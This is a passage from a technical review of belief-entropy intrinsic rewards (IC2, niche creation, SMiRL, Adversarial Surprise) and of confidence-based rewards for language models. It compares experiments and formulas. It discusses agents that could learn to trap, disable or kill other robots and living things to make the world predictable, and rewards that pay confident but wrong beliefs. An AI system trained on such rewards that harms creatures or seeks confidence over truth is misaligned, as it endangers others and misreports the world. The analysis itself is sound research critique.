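Sixteen independent distributions cannot express that two variables go together. Suppose one variable codes the row of an object and another the column, and the object is either top left or bottom right in a two-by-two grid. Independent probabilities spread the belief over all four cells and give an entropy of 2 bits, when the right answer is 1. IC2 therefore follows five particles, which are five sampled latent states, each with its own prediction and correction. A particle's weight is proportional to

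$$\frac{p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,p(o_t\mid z_t)}{q(z_t)},$$

so it rises when the latent state follows plausibly from the previous one and explains the image well. The belief is the weighted mixture of the five distributions. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) supports the use of several particles. It tested them in a model based on Dreamer, a widely used agent that trains its policy on futures imagined by its world model. In a game of evading predators that switch strategy at random, several particles did better than a single sample. Two were enough, though in that game the agent could see everything.

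Rhinehart and colleagues compute the latent visitation $\bar q$ by storing every belief from the episode so far. By the end of a 500-step episode, $\bar q$ is a mixture of about 2,500 distributions. Its entropy has no simple formula, but the model can compute $\log\bar q$ for any sampled latent state, so averages over samples can approximate the exact rewards.

The policy is a small network that receives the posterior's probabilities instead of the image. Training the policy does not backpropagate gradients into the world model. Rhinehart and colleagues chose this for simplicity, but it also prevents the policy's training from directly changing the beliefs its reward depends on. The policy still influences those beliefs through the experience it collects.

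### Why another policy has to collect data

An agent can earn high reward by hiding from moving objects if its world model has not learned to represent them, which can easily happen early in training. If the agent stays in an empty room next to a room full of moving particles (here, coloured dots), the world model receives only images of the empty room and soon predicts them almost perfectly. The certainty and niche creation rewards are then near their maximum, so the agent has no incentive to go and stop the dots.

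The separate exploration policy is meant to break this circle. In each round of training, each policy plays 20 episodes, and all 40 are added to the dataset used to train the world model. The explorer's reward is the disagreement among seven dynamics models, which is high where the data do not yet show what happens next. Once the dataset includes images of the dots, the world model can learn that they exist and keep moving out of view, and staying in the empty room should then earn less reward. The explorer moves on when the seven models agree on how the dots behave, whereas a reward for raw prediction error would keep it there for as long as the dots moved at random. Rhinehart and colleagues think random actions may sometimes provide enough exploration, but that the method needs a deliberate exploration strategy to be practical in general.

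Exploration cannot give an agent information that its sensors never record. In classical state estimation, the designer lists the variables and the system is uncertain about their values, which makes them "known unknowns". A learned latent state can lack a variable altogether because the observations never revealed it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) draws this distinction in experiments with cooking-inspired tasks on real hardware. An ordinary camera does not measure how hot a pan is, for example, so a model trained on its images may not represent temperature at all, and the agent would then have no uncertainty about it to reduce.

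### Beliefs from a single image

*Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods* (Fountas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that minimises expected free energy. An encoder takes the current image and outputs a mean and a variance for each of ten latent variables, so the belief is a ten-dimensional Gaussian. A feed-forward transition network, with no memory beyond its input, predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. Training penalises the KL divergence between the encoder's belief and the transition network's prediction, but when the agent is running, the encoder computes the belief from the current image alone.

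Fountas and colleagues tested their agent in two environments. One is a flat sorting game in which a single image shows the object's shape and position. The other, Animal-AI, is a three-dimensional world that the agent only partly sees. In Animal-AI, they ran a "lights-off" test, blanking the agent's view at random steps. The agent could bridge short gaps by running the transition network forward from its last latent state, but it did worse the longer its view was blank. They suggest extending the agent with a recurrent transition network.

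Occlusion may be harder for an agent to handle than darkness. In darkness, the agent can fall back on its predictions, but when an object passes behind a wall, the encoder still receives a clear image of the wall and computes a new belief from that image alone. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) gives similar examples, in which one image may not show whether a target is behind an obstacle or whether the agent has already been down a corridor. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), Dreamer's recurrent state-space model was designed to overcome this memoryless inference by conditioning the latent state on both the current image and a recurrent summary of the past.

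In the two-room example, if an agent with memory looks away after one reading, the entropy of its belief is still only 0.68 bits a step later and 0.95 bits after five steps. An agent without memory that sees a blank wall can only assign even odds, so its entropy is 1 bit at once. The difference is greatest for an object that the agent has stopped, because an agent without memory becomes uncertain even about that object as soon as it looks away. It therefore gains much less certainty from stopping things.

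### Latent entropy is not the entropy of the world

Belief-based rewards measure uncertainty about a learned variable, and several things can separate this from uncertainty about the hidden state.

Belief entropy depends partly on how the model codes the world. If an object may be in any of four cells but the latent state records only the left or right half, the belief entropy can be zero while 1 bit of real uncertainty remains. With continuous latent states, entropy also depends on the units. Doubling the scale of a ten-dimensional Gaussian adds 10 bits to its entropy, although the agent knows no less. KL divergences do not change under such rescaling, so state information gain and the IC2 reward avoid this problem, while the certainty and niche creation rewards do not. IC2's categorical variables also avoid it, but they have limited capacity. The larger IC2 grid world has five moving dots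 in an area of 225 cells, and their positions alone could take up to 39 of the 64 available bits.

With a recurrent memory, belief entropy can also understate the agent's uncertainty. IC2's decoder reconstructs only the current image, so the training objective doesn't require the latent state to represent a goat that is out of view. The GRU's memory can store where the goat was last seen, and the prior may not spread over the goat's possible positions until the agent turns back to look. Such a model could predict images as well as any other and still have low belief entropy while the goat moves unseen. An agent with this model could get a high certainty reward by keeping the goat out of view, even after thorough exploration.

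Approximate inference adds another error, because the posterior in IC2 uses past and present images but no later ones. *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Becker and Neumann, 2022) shows that training with this kind of posterior makes a model overestimate the randomness of the world. In the paper's illustration, someone holding a box says that there is a hamster inside, and then a cat jumps out. A sensible observer would conclude that the person was wrong, but a model that cannot revise its earlier belief has to assign some probability to hamsters turning into cats.

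In a simple simulated system with four state variables and a known transition variance of 0.01, a model trained in the usual way learned a much larger variance, while one that could use later observations to revise earlier beliefs recovered the true value. IC2's objective has the same form as the one used to train the first model, so its beliefs about unseen objects probably spread too fast. Even an object the agent has stopped may seem to drift once it is out of sight.

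When Becker and Neumann corrected a standard model's inference by letting it use later observations, its agents performed worse. They think the exaggerated randomness had been protecting the agents from overconfident predictions. Their redesigned model combines exact updates in the latent space with a separate estimate of what the model has not yet learned. It matched the standard model on ordinary control tasks and did better when images were missing or partly covered.

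In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem in a model's uncertainty about its own predictions. They trained recurrent state-space models on four simulated movement tasks, had them predict 50 steps ahead, and ran the same actions in the simulator for comparison. Disagreement among five prediction networks, which measured uncertainty, was correctly high at unfamiliar starting points. But as the models predicted further ahead, disagreement fell to its normal level while the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The predicted states seemed to drift towards familiar regions of the latent space, where the networks agree. This happened with both Gaussian and categorical latent states.

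The finding matters less for IC2's explorer, which measures disagreement one step at a time on latent states just corrected using a real image. It is a bigger problem for an agent that scores long imagined plans by how much it expects to learn, because disagreement can vanish where the model is most wrong.

Low latent entropy might reflect any of these errors, so Rhinehart and colleagues also used the simulator to measure the entropy of the objects' true positions. The agents never had access to this information.

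### Rewarding correct predictions instead

An agent can also learn to gather information without an explicit belief. *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards* (Satsangi, Lim and colleagues, 2020) describes a deep anticipatory network, which consists of two networks trained together. The first chooses where to look. The second uses the history of actions and observations to guess an unknown variable, such as a person's location. The first network receives a reward of 1 when the guess is right and 0 when it is wrong.

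If the agent's belief over $n$ values is $b$, the best guess is right with probability $\max_i b_i$. This probability is high when the belief is sharp, and Satsangi and colleagues work out how closely it follows negative entropy. With natural logarithms and a constant shift that does not affect the choice of action,

$$0\le -H(b)-\big(\max_i b_i-\log(e+n-1)\big)\le \log(e+n-1)-1.$$

For two values the error is at most 0.31 nats. For 50 values it can reach 2.9 nats, which makes the guarantee weak because the entropy itself cannot exceed 3.9 nats. The two rewards can also rank beliefs differently. For example, the beliefs (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) and (1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6) give the same chance of a correct guess, but their entropies are 1 bit and about 1.8 bits. A reward for correct guesses does not increase when the agent rules out alternatives unless the best guess becomes more probable. Satsangi and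 colleagues show that offering several kinds of prediction, including an option to abstain, can make the error arbitrarily small.

One test of the method used recordings of people walking through a shopping mall. At each step the agent chose one of ten cameras and guessed the person's position on a 50-by-50 grid. It outperformed random camera choice and an agent rewarded for keeping the person in view. A particle filter, which tracks an explicit belief with many samples, earned less than half as much reward even with 1,500 particles, though it relied on a simple Gaussian model of how people move. In another test, the agent uncovered images of handwritten digits piece by piece and guessed the digit at each of 12 steps. It guessed correctly on more than ten steps on average, and it learned faster with a reward at every step than with one only at the end.

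Unlike belief entropy, this reward depends on the truth, so an agent that is confident and wrong earns nothing. But someone has to supply the true values during training. *Sensor Control for Information Gain in Dynamic, Sparse and Partially Observed Environments* (2022), which builds on the method, also trains the guessing network on true values, but after training it needs only the network that chooses where to look. True values are easy to obtain in a simulator, but the designer has to decide in advance which variable matters, while IC2 is supposed to discover the moving objects for itself. A prediction reward also doesn't favour control. In the four-cell example, the agent would guess correctly every time whether it watched the object or stopped it, so both would earn the same reward, as they do under the certainty reward.

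*Apple* (2025) uses a graded version of the right-or-wrong reward. The agent predicts a property, such as an object's class or pose, at every step, and its reward includes the prediction loss. For classes, this can be the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log of the probability the agent gave the true answer. If the agent's probabilities are correct, the expected loss equals the belief entropy exactly, without the approximation error of the right-or-wrong reward.

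### Models that predict without reconstructing

Many recent world models have no decoder, so they need not store every detail of an image. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, an encoder turns each image into a vector called an embedding, and a predictor learns to forecast the next embedding. Training needs an extra loss term to stop the encoder from giving every image the same embedding. *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) reports that, in a small simulated system with strong irrelevant noise, probabilistic JEPAs filtered out the noise, while models that reconstructed their observations failed to learn a useful representation.

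Most JEPAs, however, are deterministic and output a single point, which has no spread for a reward to measure. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (Arnez and Gomez-Villa, 2026) treats the embedding as a belief by assuming a small amount of noise around it. The noise is the same for every image, so a certainty reward would be constant and could not guide the agent. The paper concludes that such models can imitate most of expected free energy, but that none has yet computed the part that rewards information about future states.

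Other 2026 designs build uncertainty into the model. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) represents the latent state as a density matrix, a tool from quantum mechanics, which serves as an explicit belief over possible continuations. Its predictor preserves that belief through imagined steps with no new images. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) uses a predictor to sample several possible futures and treats the variance among them as a measure of uncertainty.

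Their example is a robot looking for a fridge. If the fridge stood to the robot's right in the training data, a deterministic model predicts one there whenever the robot turns right, even in a kitchen where the fridge is on the left. In a simulated kitchen with the target mostly hidden at the start, the deterministic model succeeded in none of six trials. The sampling model succeeded in one, and in five when the planner also gave a bonus to uncertain outcomes. With the target in full view, the bonus lowered success from 21 to 19 of 22 trials. There were few trials, but the results fit the idea that the bonus helps only when something is hidden.

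Feng and colleagues describe the variance as a practical exploration bonus because it gives only an upper bound on entropy, often a loose one. It also doesn't distinguish useful information from noise, so a screen showing random pictures could attract the robot as much as a closed cupboard.

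## Do agents rewarded for stable beliefs stabilise their surroundings?

Some do. In every environment that Rhinehart and colleagues tried, the IC2 agent stopped or killed more moving things than an agent acting at random, with no outside reward for doing so. The comparison between rewards fits the theory less well. In the four-cell example, only the niche-creation reward made stopping the object the single best choice, but agents trained on it always did worse than random actions in the experiments. IC2 scores stopping an object no higher than never looking at it, yet it produced the best results overall.

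### Dots, monsters and a bouncing box

Rhinehart and colleagues needed environments in which the agent receives images, sees only part of the world and can affect things that move. In many standard benchmarks the agent can see almost everything, so the team built some environments and picked others that fit.

TwoRoom is a grid with an empty room on the left and a busy room on the right, where coloured dots move and bounce off the walls. The agent can step in four directions, do nothing, or "tag" a dot within its view, which permanently stops the dot and darkens its colour. The small version has 5 by 5 cells, two dots and a view of 3 by 3 cells. The large version has 15 by 15 cells, five dots and a view of 5 by 5 cells. The dots start at random places in the busy room, and an episode lasts 100 steps. Control here means the share of dots tagged, and visibility means the share in view.

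DefendTheCenter is a scenario in VizDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom. The agent stands in a circular arena while monsters close in on it. At each step it must turn left, turn right or shoot. After 500 steps, the experimenters record how many monsters were killed and how many were in view on average.

In OneRoomCapture3D, the agent shares a large three-dimensional room with a bouncing box. The agent turns in steps of 20 degrees, moves forward or backward, and can tag the box when close to it, which freezes the box and turns it from yellow to purple. The agent can also pin the box by standing next to it. Episodes last 150 steps, and the control measure is the share of time the box is captured, whether frozen or pinned.

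TwoRoom and the box room also have a stricter measure, the entropy of the objects' true positions in the simulator over an episode. It is computed from simple counts in the TwoRoom grid, and from a Gaussian fitted to the box's path in the box room.

### How the agents compared

Rhinehart and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of the four belief-based rewards and on the sum of niche creation and state information gain. They compared these agents with two earlier methods, SMiRL and an empowerment method by Zhao, Lu, Abbeel and Tiomkin. SMiRL here rewarded the agent for familiar images. The empowerment method estimates from an image how much influence the agent currently has and uses that estimate as the reward. They used a random policy as the lower reference point and an "oracle" with privileged information as the upper one. In TwoRoom and the box room the oracle was a script that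 went to the nearest moving object and froze it, and in Doom it was a network trained on the game's real reward.

They trained each method three times with different random seeds and evaluated each run over 50 episodes at 5 million environment steps. Fifty episodes are enough to measure one trained policy quite well, but three runs give little indication of how a fourth would have performed.

Each cell in the table below gives the control measure first and visibility second. For the dots and the box, both are percentages. For Doom, they are the number of monsters killed and the average number in view.

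| Agent | Small TwoRoom | Large TwoRoom | Box room | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95 / 66 | 58 / 46 | 73 / 67 | 28.2 / 0.94 |
| Niche creation + state information gain | 92 / 94 | 67 / 50 | 84 / 88 | 0.0 / 1.16 |
| Niche creation | 50 / 46 | 0 / 0 | 39 / 1 | 10.0 / 0.75 |
| Certainty | 6 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 29 / 16 | 7.2 / 0.92 |
| State information gain | 0 / 55 | 26 / 23 | 57 / 54 | 0.2 / 1.15 |
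| SMiRL | 25 / 27 | 11 / 9 | 46 / 20 | 7.6 / 0.89 |
| Empowerment | 0 / 46 | 0 / 0 | 49 / 22 | 16.2 / 0.86 |
| Random | 61 / 28 | 27 / 14 | 54 / 16 | 14.2 / 0.90 |
| Oracle | 98 / 91 | 89 / 46 | 95 / 96 | 28.0 / 0.80 |

IC2 is the only reward that beat random actions in all four columns. It matched the oracle in Doom and nearly matched it in the small TwoRoom. In the large TwoRoom and the box room, it scored about halfway between random actions and the oracle.

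The agent rewarded for the sum of niche creation and information gain did even better on dots in the large TwoRoom and on capturing the box, but it killed no monsters. Rhinehart and colleagues write in their summary that both rewards led agents to find and shoot the monsters, but their kill count and more detailed account contradict this for the sum. The detailed account describes this agent as behaving much like the one rewarded for information gain alone. They suspect that the information-gain part of the reward outweighed the rest.

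The agent rewarded only for information gain turned until a monster was close, then swung the camera back and forth around it. A nearby monster fills much of the image and moves unpredictably, so every frame is informative. In the small TwoRoom, this agent kept the dots in view 55% of the time and never tagged one, as the four-cell example predicts. In the large TwoRoom and the box room, it stopped things about as often as random actions did, so the description "watches without interfering" fits it less well in those rooms.

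In Doom, the niche-creation agent shot the monsters it could see when they first appeared, then alternated between turning left and turning right. The agent cannot stand still, so this is the closest it can get to staying put, and it keeps the camera on ground the agent has just cleared. It had fewer monsters in view than any other agent, including the oracle, and killed fewer monsters than the random policy. In the box room, it had the box in view 1% of the time, against 16% for random actions, presumably because it found a place to look where little happened.

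Rhinehart and colleagues report that SMiRL agents tended to hide from moving objects, but the averages only partly support this. SMiRL tagged far fewer dots than the random policy in both versions of TwoRoom, but it saw them about as often in the small version, and it saw the box slightly more often in the box room. The empowerment agent looked at the dots in the small TwoRoom and at the box somewhat more than the random policy did, but it controlled neither.

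### Captured, but still moving

The IC2 agent tended to capture the box by walking up and freezing it. The agent trained on the sum tended to trap the box against a wall without freezing it, so the box bounced between the wall and the agent at every step. Rhinehart and colleagues think the box's remaining movement earned this agent some extra information gain.

Both count as capture, but the stricter measure, the entropy of the box's true position, distinguishes them. It was 0.12 under random actions and −2.58 under the oracle (the entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative). IC2 reduced it to −0.96. The sum captured the box more often than IC2 but reduced the entropy only to −0.06, hardly better than random, partly because some of its training runs went badly.

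The large TwoRoom has a similar gap between the two measures. IC2 tagged 58% of the dots there, yet the entropy of the dots' true positions was 3.13, compared with 3.40 for random actions and 1.02 for the oracle. The sum did somewhat better at 2.83. The gap may exist because the agents tagged their dots late. The entropy covers the whole episode, so a dot that wanders for 80 steps before the agent stops it still counts as spread out. The published results don't include tagging times, which would settle this. The small TwoRoom doesn't have this problem, and IC2 lowered the entropy there from 1.19 to 0.22, close to the oracle's 0.13.

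### Why did IC2 do better than niche creation?

One possible explanation is that the learned world model kept low-entropy beliefs about dots that were out of view, which would make the empty room the easiest place to earn the certainty and niche creation rewards. This fits the results in the large TwoRoom, where the agents trained on certainty and on niche creation tagged no dots and almost never had one in view. But nobody compared these agents' belief entropy with the real uncertainty about the unseen dots, so the explanation is untested.

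It is also unclear why IC2 agents went into the busy room. Rhinehart and colleagues credit the entropy bonus, which they say encourages exploration. The reward formulas suggest how this could work. The niche creation reward is the certainty reward plus the IC2 reward, so an agent trained on it is penalised twice for entering the busy room, once because its beliefs keep changing and again because they become less certain. The IC2 agent is penalised only for the change, so it may stay near the dots long enough to find out that tagging stops them. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment varied the size of the bonus.

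These environments may also make it hard for an agent to stay constantly ignorant. The Doom agent can't leave, and the monsters come to it. In the box room, the box will keep bouncing into view unless the agent finds a suitable wall to face. Hiding is easy in TwoRoom, but after an agent looks away from a dot, its belief spreads out over several steps, and each change lowers the IC2 reward.

A simple check would be to script one agent to sit in the dark room and another to tag the dots, then compare their IC2 rewards using the trained world model. The reward traces that Rhinehart and colleagues published cover only the first 20 steps of a few selected episodes in the box room, in which the agent watches the box, traps it or freezes it. Watching without capturing earned little under every reward except certainty, and freezing earned a lot under every reward except information gain. This supports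 the claim that IC2 rewards freezing more than watching. None of the traces shows the case in doubt, an agent that never looks.

Small differences between rewards may also be due to chance. If two rewards were equally good, all three runs of one would beat all three runs of the other 1 time in 10. With this many rewards and environments, some wins of this kind are likely to be luck. I would not expect luck to explain 28 kills against 10, but it could easily explain 67% of dots against 58%.

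### How much control is this?

Tagging a dot is clearly a form of control, but how much more the results show depends on the environments, which all contain things the agent can stop or kill with a single action. A tagged dot never moves again, so it needs no upkeep, whereas a fence that goats can knock over would. The agent can also easily discover how to stop things by accident. Random actions tagged 61% of the dots in the small TwoRoom and captured the box 54% of the time. The experiments therefore largely test whether a reward encourages or discourages something the agent would soon discover anyway, and most of the rewards discouraged it.

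In Doom, the IC2 agent typically rotated in one direction and reliably shot monsters as they came into view. An agent with no beliefs that just kept turning and firing might also kill many of them. The random policy doesn't test this well because its left and right turns largely cancel out, and the comparison included no scripted turn-and-shoot policy.

The comparison with SMiRL does not isolate the effect of the reward either. Berseth and colleagues designed SMiRL for agents that see the full state, but here it scored only the current partial view. Rhinehart and colleagues acknowledge that SMiRL could be extended to partial views either by treating the image as the state or by using a world model's beliefs, and they regard niche creation as the second kind of extension. Niche creation did better than SMiRL in the small TwoRoom and in Doom, but worse in the large TwoRoom and the box room,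 so replacing images with beliefs did not reliably produce control. The improvement came with an additional term, either the entropy bonus in IC2 or the information gain in the sum.

### Surprise minimisers with a light switch

*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) tested SMiRL in different, partially observed environments. These were grid worlds with four rooms, some empty and some with lights that changed colour at random, and the agent saw only a small area around itself. SMiRL agents stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face a wall. Rhinehart, Berseth and Levine also co-wrote the IC2 paper, so this is not an independent check.

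In a related environment, the SMiRL agents did learn to use a switch that stopped the lights from changing. These agents had no world model and no beliefs about unseen objects. An agent rewarded only for predictable images may therefore stabilise its surroundings when a switch is easy to reach, and hide when hiding is easier.

Fickinger and colleagues also derived the dark-room problem formally, for worlds in which each observation can come from only one state. In such worlds,

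$$H(d(o))=\mathbb{E}_{d(s)}\,H(o\mid s)+H(d(s)),$$

where $d(o)$ and $d(s)$ are the distributions of observations and states that the agent visits. The first term on the right is the average noise in the observations, and the second is how widely the agent roams. An agent that minimises the total should go to the least noisy state and stay there. An agent that maximises it has the opposite problem, because it visits each state with probability proportional to $e^{h}$, where $h$ is the noise in that state, in nats. Suppose one room always looks the same and another shows one of 100 equally likely pictures. The maximiser then spends 100/101 of its time, about 99%, looking at random pictures. This trap is known as the "noisy TV" problem.

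Their remedy, Adversarial Surprise, has two policies take turns controlling the same body. The Control policy's reward is $\log p_\theta(o_t)$, where $p_\theta$ is a simple model of the images seen so far in the episode. The Explore policy's reward is the negative of what Control receives on its next turn, so Explore tries to leave the body where Control will find it hard to make observations predictable. Control is rewarded only in the second half of its turn, so it can cause some disruption while it prepares a more predictable situation, without the temporary loss of reward that IC2 agents suffer while they trap a box.

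The Control policy first learned to walk to the dark room, and the Explore policy then learned to walk back out and get as far from the door as possible. Control next learned to shut the door during its first turn, which made it harder for Explore to get back to the lights. The shut door is a lasting change to the environment, but it works by confining the agent, and the lights keep flashing next door. In the version with a switch, Adversarial Surprise used the switch about as often as SMiRL, and more often when $p_\theta$ was reset after each pair of turns.

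The accompanying theorem is about exploration. If the agent can reach a dark room from anywhere in a fixed number of steps, the game takes the agent to within that many steps of every state. In the proof, Control retreats to a dark room on each turn, so the guarantee doesn't require the agent to stabilise anything.

The reported gains may also be inflated, because Fickinger and colleagues ran six seeds per method and compared only the top three, as a measure of best-case performance. If scores are normally distributed across runs, this raises a method's average by about 0.7 standard deviations, so it helps the least consistent methods most.

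### Butterflies and mazes

In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, again including Berseth, asked when minimising surprise is the right objective. Most of the environments were fully visible to the agents, and the agents had no belief model, so the results bear on IC2 only indirectly.

One agent was trained to minimise surprise and another to maximise it, with no task reward. In a grid with randomly moving butterflies, the minimiser learned to catch them, because a caught butterfly no longer changes the scene. In a maze where nothing moved, it stood still. The maximiser avoided the butterflies and found its way to the maze's goal. In Tetris, the minimiser learned to keep a game going for more than 200 steps, and surprise was a better training signal than the reward for clearing rows.

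A third agent chose between the two objectives at the start of each episode. It used a bandit algorithm, which tries each option and gradually favours the one with better feedback. The feedback for episode $m$ was

$$f_m=\left|\frac{H_m-H_{\text{rand}}}{H_{\text{rand}}}\right|,$$

where $H_m$ is the entropy of the states visited in that episode and $H_{\text{rand}}$ is the same quantity for a random agent. The idea is that an agent has control if it can push the entropy well away from what random actions produce, in either direction.

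On a 32-by-32 map, this agent settled on minimising surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies. On a 10-by-10 map, it settled on maximising surprise and avoided them. Random movement already catches most butterflies on a small map, so avoiding them differed from random behaviour at least as much as catching them would have. The agent also settled on maximising surprise and avoided the butterflies when Hugessen and colleagues packed the large map densely with them.

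A claim that an agent stabilises its surroundings needs evidence of the direction of the change as well as its size. This matters for the IC2 results, because random actions also stop most of the dots in the small TwoRoom. Random actions left the entropy of the dots' positions at 1.19 there, while the agent trained on information gain left it at 1.95. A measure like $f_m$ would count that as considerable control, even though the agent stabilised nothing.

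The two follow-up papers also report different results for Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. Fickinger and colleagues report that SMiRL performed best in this game, and explain that low entropy there goes with not being hit by cars. In the Atari version that Hugessen and colleagues tested, the surprise minimiser scored zero, the same as an agent that never crossed. The teams used different learning algorithms and rules for selecting runs, and either difference could explain the results. At the least, the same kind of reward can lead to quite different behaviour in the same game.

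### Replications and later work

A search found no independent replication of IC2 and no later agent that uses it as a baseline, although a more thorough search might find one. *Intrinsic Control of Variational Beliefs in Dynamic Partially-Observed Visual Environments* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is an earlier version of the same study, presented at a workshop in the same year. Hugessen and colleagues cite IC2 as a promising result for surprise minimisation but compare their agent with SMiRL instead. Hardware requirements are unlikely to be the obstacle, since Rhinehart and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a desktop computer with a single consumer graphics card.

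Later papers that combine entropy with partial observation tend to have other goals. *Active Perception with Initial-State Uncertainty* (2024) describes an agent that chooses what to sense so it can work out where a system started. No action can change that starting point, so there is nothing to stabilise. *How to Explore with Belief* (2024) does the opposite of IC2, training agents to visit as wide a range of hidden states as possible from only partial, noisy observations.

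The most similar work is probably *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026), in which an agent earns a bonus whenever its belief entropy falls. The bonus is added to the game's own reward and shrinks from one match to the next, so that the agent investigates early and uses what it has learned later. It rewards the agent for becoming certain, whereas the certainty reward continues for as long as the agent stays certain, so an agent with this bonus has less reason to keep its surroundings stable. The terminology has also moved away from IC2. In the overview *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), "entropy" objectives reward visits to rarely seen states.

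### The warning about other robots and living things

Rhinehart and colleagues warn against giving niche-based rewards to several robots that share an environment. Each robot would probably learn to trap or disable the others, because a disabled robot is easy to predict. Without safeguards, an agent near living things might learn to trap or destroy them for the same reason. The paper mentions an exception for an agent that estimates it can avoid more uncertainty in future by cooperating.

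The formulas partly support this worry. Suppose an agent has penned an animal into two cells, and the animal moves between them at random in full view. The latent visitation has an entropy of 1 bit, so the niche-creation reward is −1 bit per step. If the animal stops moving, the reward rises to zero. The reward is the same whether the animal is asleep, tied up or dead, so a designer who cares about the difference has to add something to the objective.

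None of the experiments included a second learning robot or anything that stood for a creature worth protecting. The closest case is Doom, where the IC2 agent killed about twice as many monsters as the random policy, although it got no reward for killing. The monsters were attacking it and it could only turn or shoot, so the result doesn't show what such an agent would do if it could also build a fence, walk away or cooperate.

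## What happens when an agent can become confident without being right?

A certainty reward does not depend on whether a belief is true, so a wrong belief can earn more than a correct one. Suppose the object in the two-room example is on the left. One agent is 99% confident that it is on the right, and another is 80% confident that it is on the left. Their beliefs have entropies of 0.08 and 0.72 bits, so if the reward is negative entropy, the wrong agent earns −0.08 and the correct one −0.72. If the reward were instead the log of the probability each agent gave to the true room, the wrong agent would earn −6.64 and the correct one −0.32.

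As with the prediction loss in *Apple*, the two kinds of reward agree on average when beliefs are calibrated, meaning that an agent is right 99% of the time when it is 99% confident. If the true probabilities are $p$ and the agent's belief is $q$, the expected log score is

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\log q]=-H(p)-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The certainty reward, $-H(q)$, is the log score that the agent would expect if its own belief were correct.

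An agent with a faulty sensor can become confident without being right. Suppose the sensor has jammed and always reports "left", but the agent still assumes that the sensor is correct 90% of the time. The agent's belief in "left" rises to 98.8% after two readings and 99.9% after three, even though the object is on the right half the time. The agent's reward for certainty keeps rising, although it learns nothing about where the object is.

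Since 2025, researchers have tested both kinds of reward on language models. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, then writes one. In this research, the model's "belief" is either that distribution or the distribution of its final answers over many attempts at the same problem. The entropy of the token distribution includes uncertainty about wording, so it can be high even when every likely continuation leads to the same answer. The token distribution is also the model's policy, because the model acts by writing tokens.

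### Rewarding confidence in any answer

Language models usually learn mathematics and coding from a reward for answers that pass a check, such as matching a known solution. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, removed the check and rewarded only confidence. For a text $y$ written by a model $\pi$, they tried two rewards:

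$$r_{\text{seq}}(y)=\sum_t\log\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t}),\qquad r_{\text{tok}}(y)=-\sum_t H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big).$$

The sequence reward is high when the model gave a high probability to the text it wrote, and the token reward is high when its next-token distribution was narrow at every step.

They trained models with 7 billion parameters on 35,000 mathematics problems and 25,000 coding problems, with four attempts per problem. For comparison, they used two standard algorithms with checked answers, GRPO and RLOO, which both score each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. They also tried rewarding answers that agreed with the model's other attempts, which does not work for code. The average scores, in percent, were:

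| Training | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| GRPO, checked answers | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| RLOO, checked answers | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| Agreement between attempts | 40.7 | – |
| Sequence confidence | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| Token confidence | 42.9 | 27.0 |

Rewarding confidence alone worked about as well as rewarding answers checked for correctness. This can happen without the model learning any new mathematics. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on seven problems and 30% of the time on three others, where it usually gives the same wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 51%. If training makes it always give its most common answer to each problem, its accuracy rises to 70%, but it also becomes completely confident in three wrong answers.

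The method therefore needs a model whose most probable answers are mostly right. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is weaker at mathematics, the better of the two confidence rewards raised the average over the same five benchmarks from 19.6 to 20.5, while RLOO reached 25.6. On a task that involved predicting an individual's values, accuracy rose from 65.9% to at most 66.3%. Agarwal and colleagues report both results as limits of the method.

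Some of the gain may not come from sharpening. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* starts from an earlier finding that *raising* entropy, with no reward for correct answers, improved a small Qwen model by 27.4% on a mathematics benchmark. If raising and lowering entropy both help at first, part of the improvement probably comes from something else, perhaps learning to present answers in the expected format. Memorised test questions could also explain it, so *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* used a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on data cleaned of test material. The model's reasoning still improved after about ten updates on a single unlabelled example, too little training to teach it much mathematics.

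### Rewarding progress towards the known answer

A language model that can search the web or ask questions has a real opportunity to gather information. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, reward each search turn for raising the probability of the known correct answer. For a question $q$ whose answer $a$ has $L$ tokens, the reward for turn $t$ is

$$r_t=\frac{1}{L}\log\pi(a\mid q,o_{\le t})-\frac{1}{L}\log\pi(a\mid q,o_{\le t-1}),$$

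where $o_{\le t}$ is everything the model has written and retrieved by that turn. The agent also receives a reward for its final answer.

This is closely related to state information gain. In the two-room example, a correct first reading raises the log probability of the true room by 0.85 bits, and a wrong one lowers it by 2.32 bits. Since the sensor is right 90% of the time, the average change is 0.53 bits, exactly the expected information gain. Unlike state information gain, however, this reward penalizes the agent for misleading evidence. If one reading of "left" and one of "right" cancel out, the changes in log probability sum to zero, whereas state information gain gives a total reward of 1.27 bits for the two readings.

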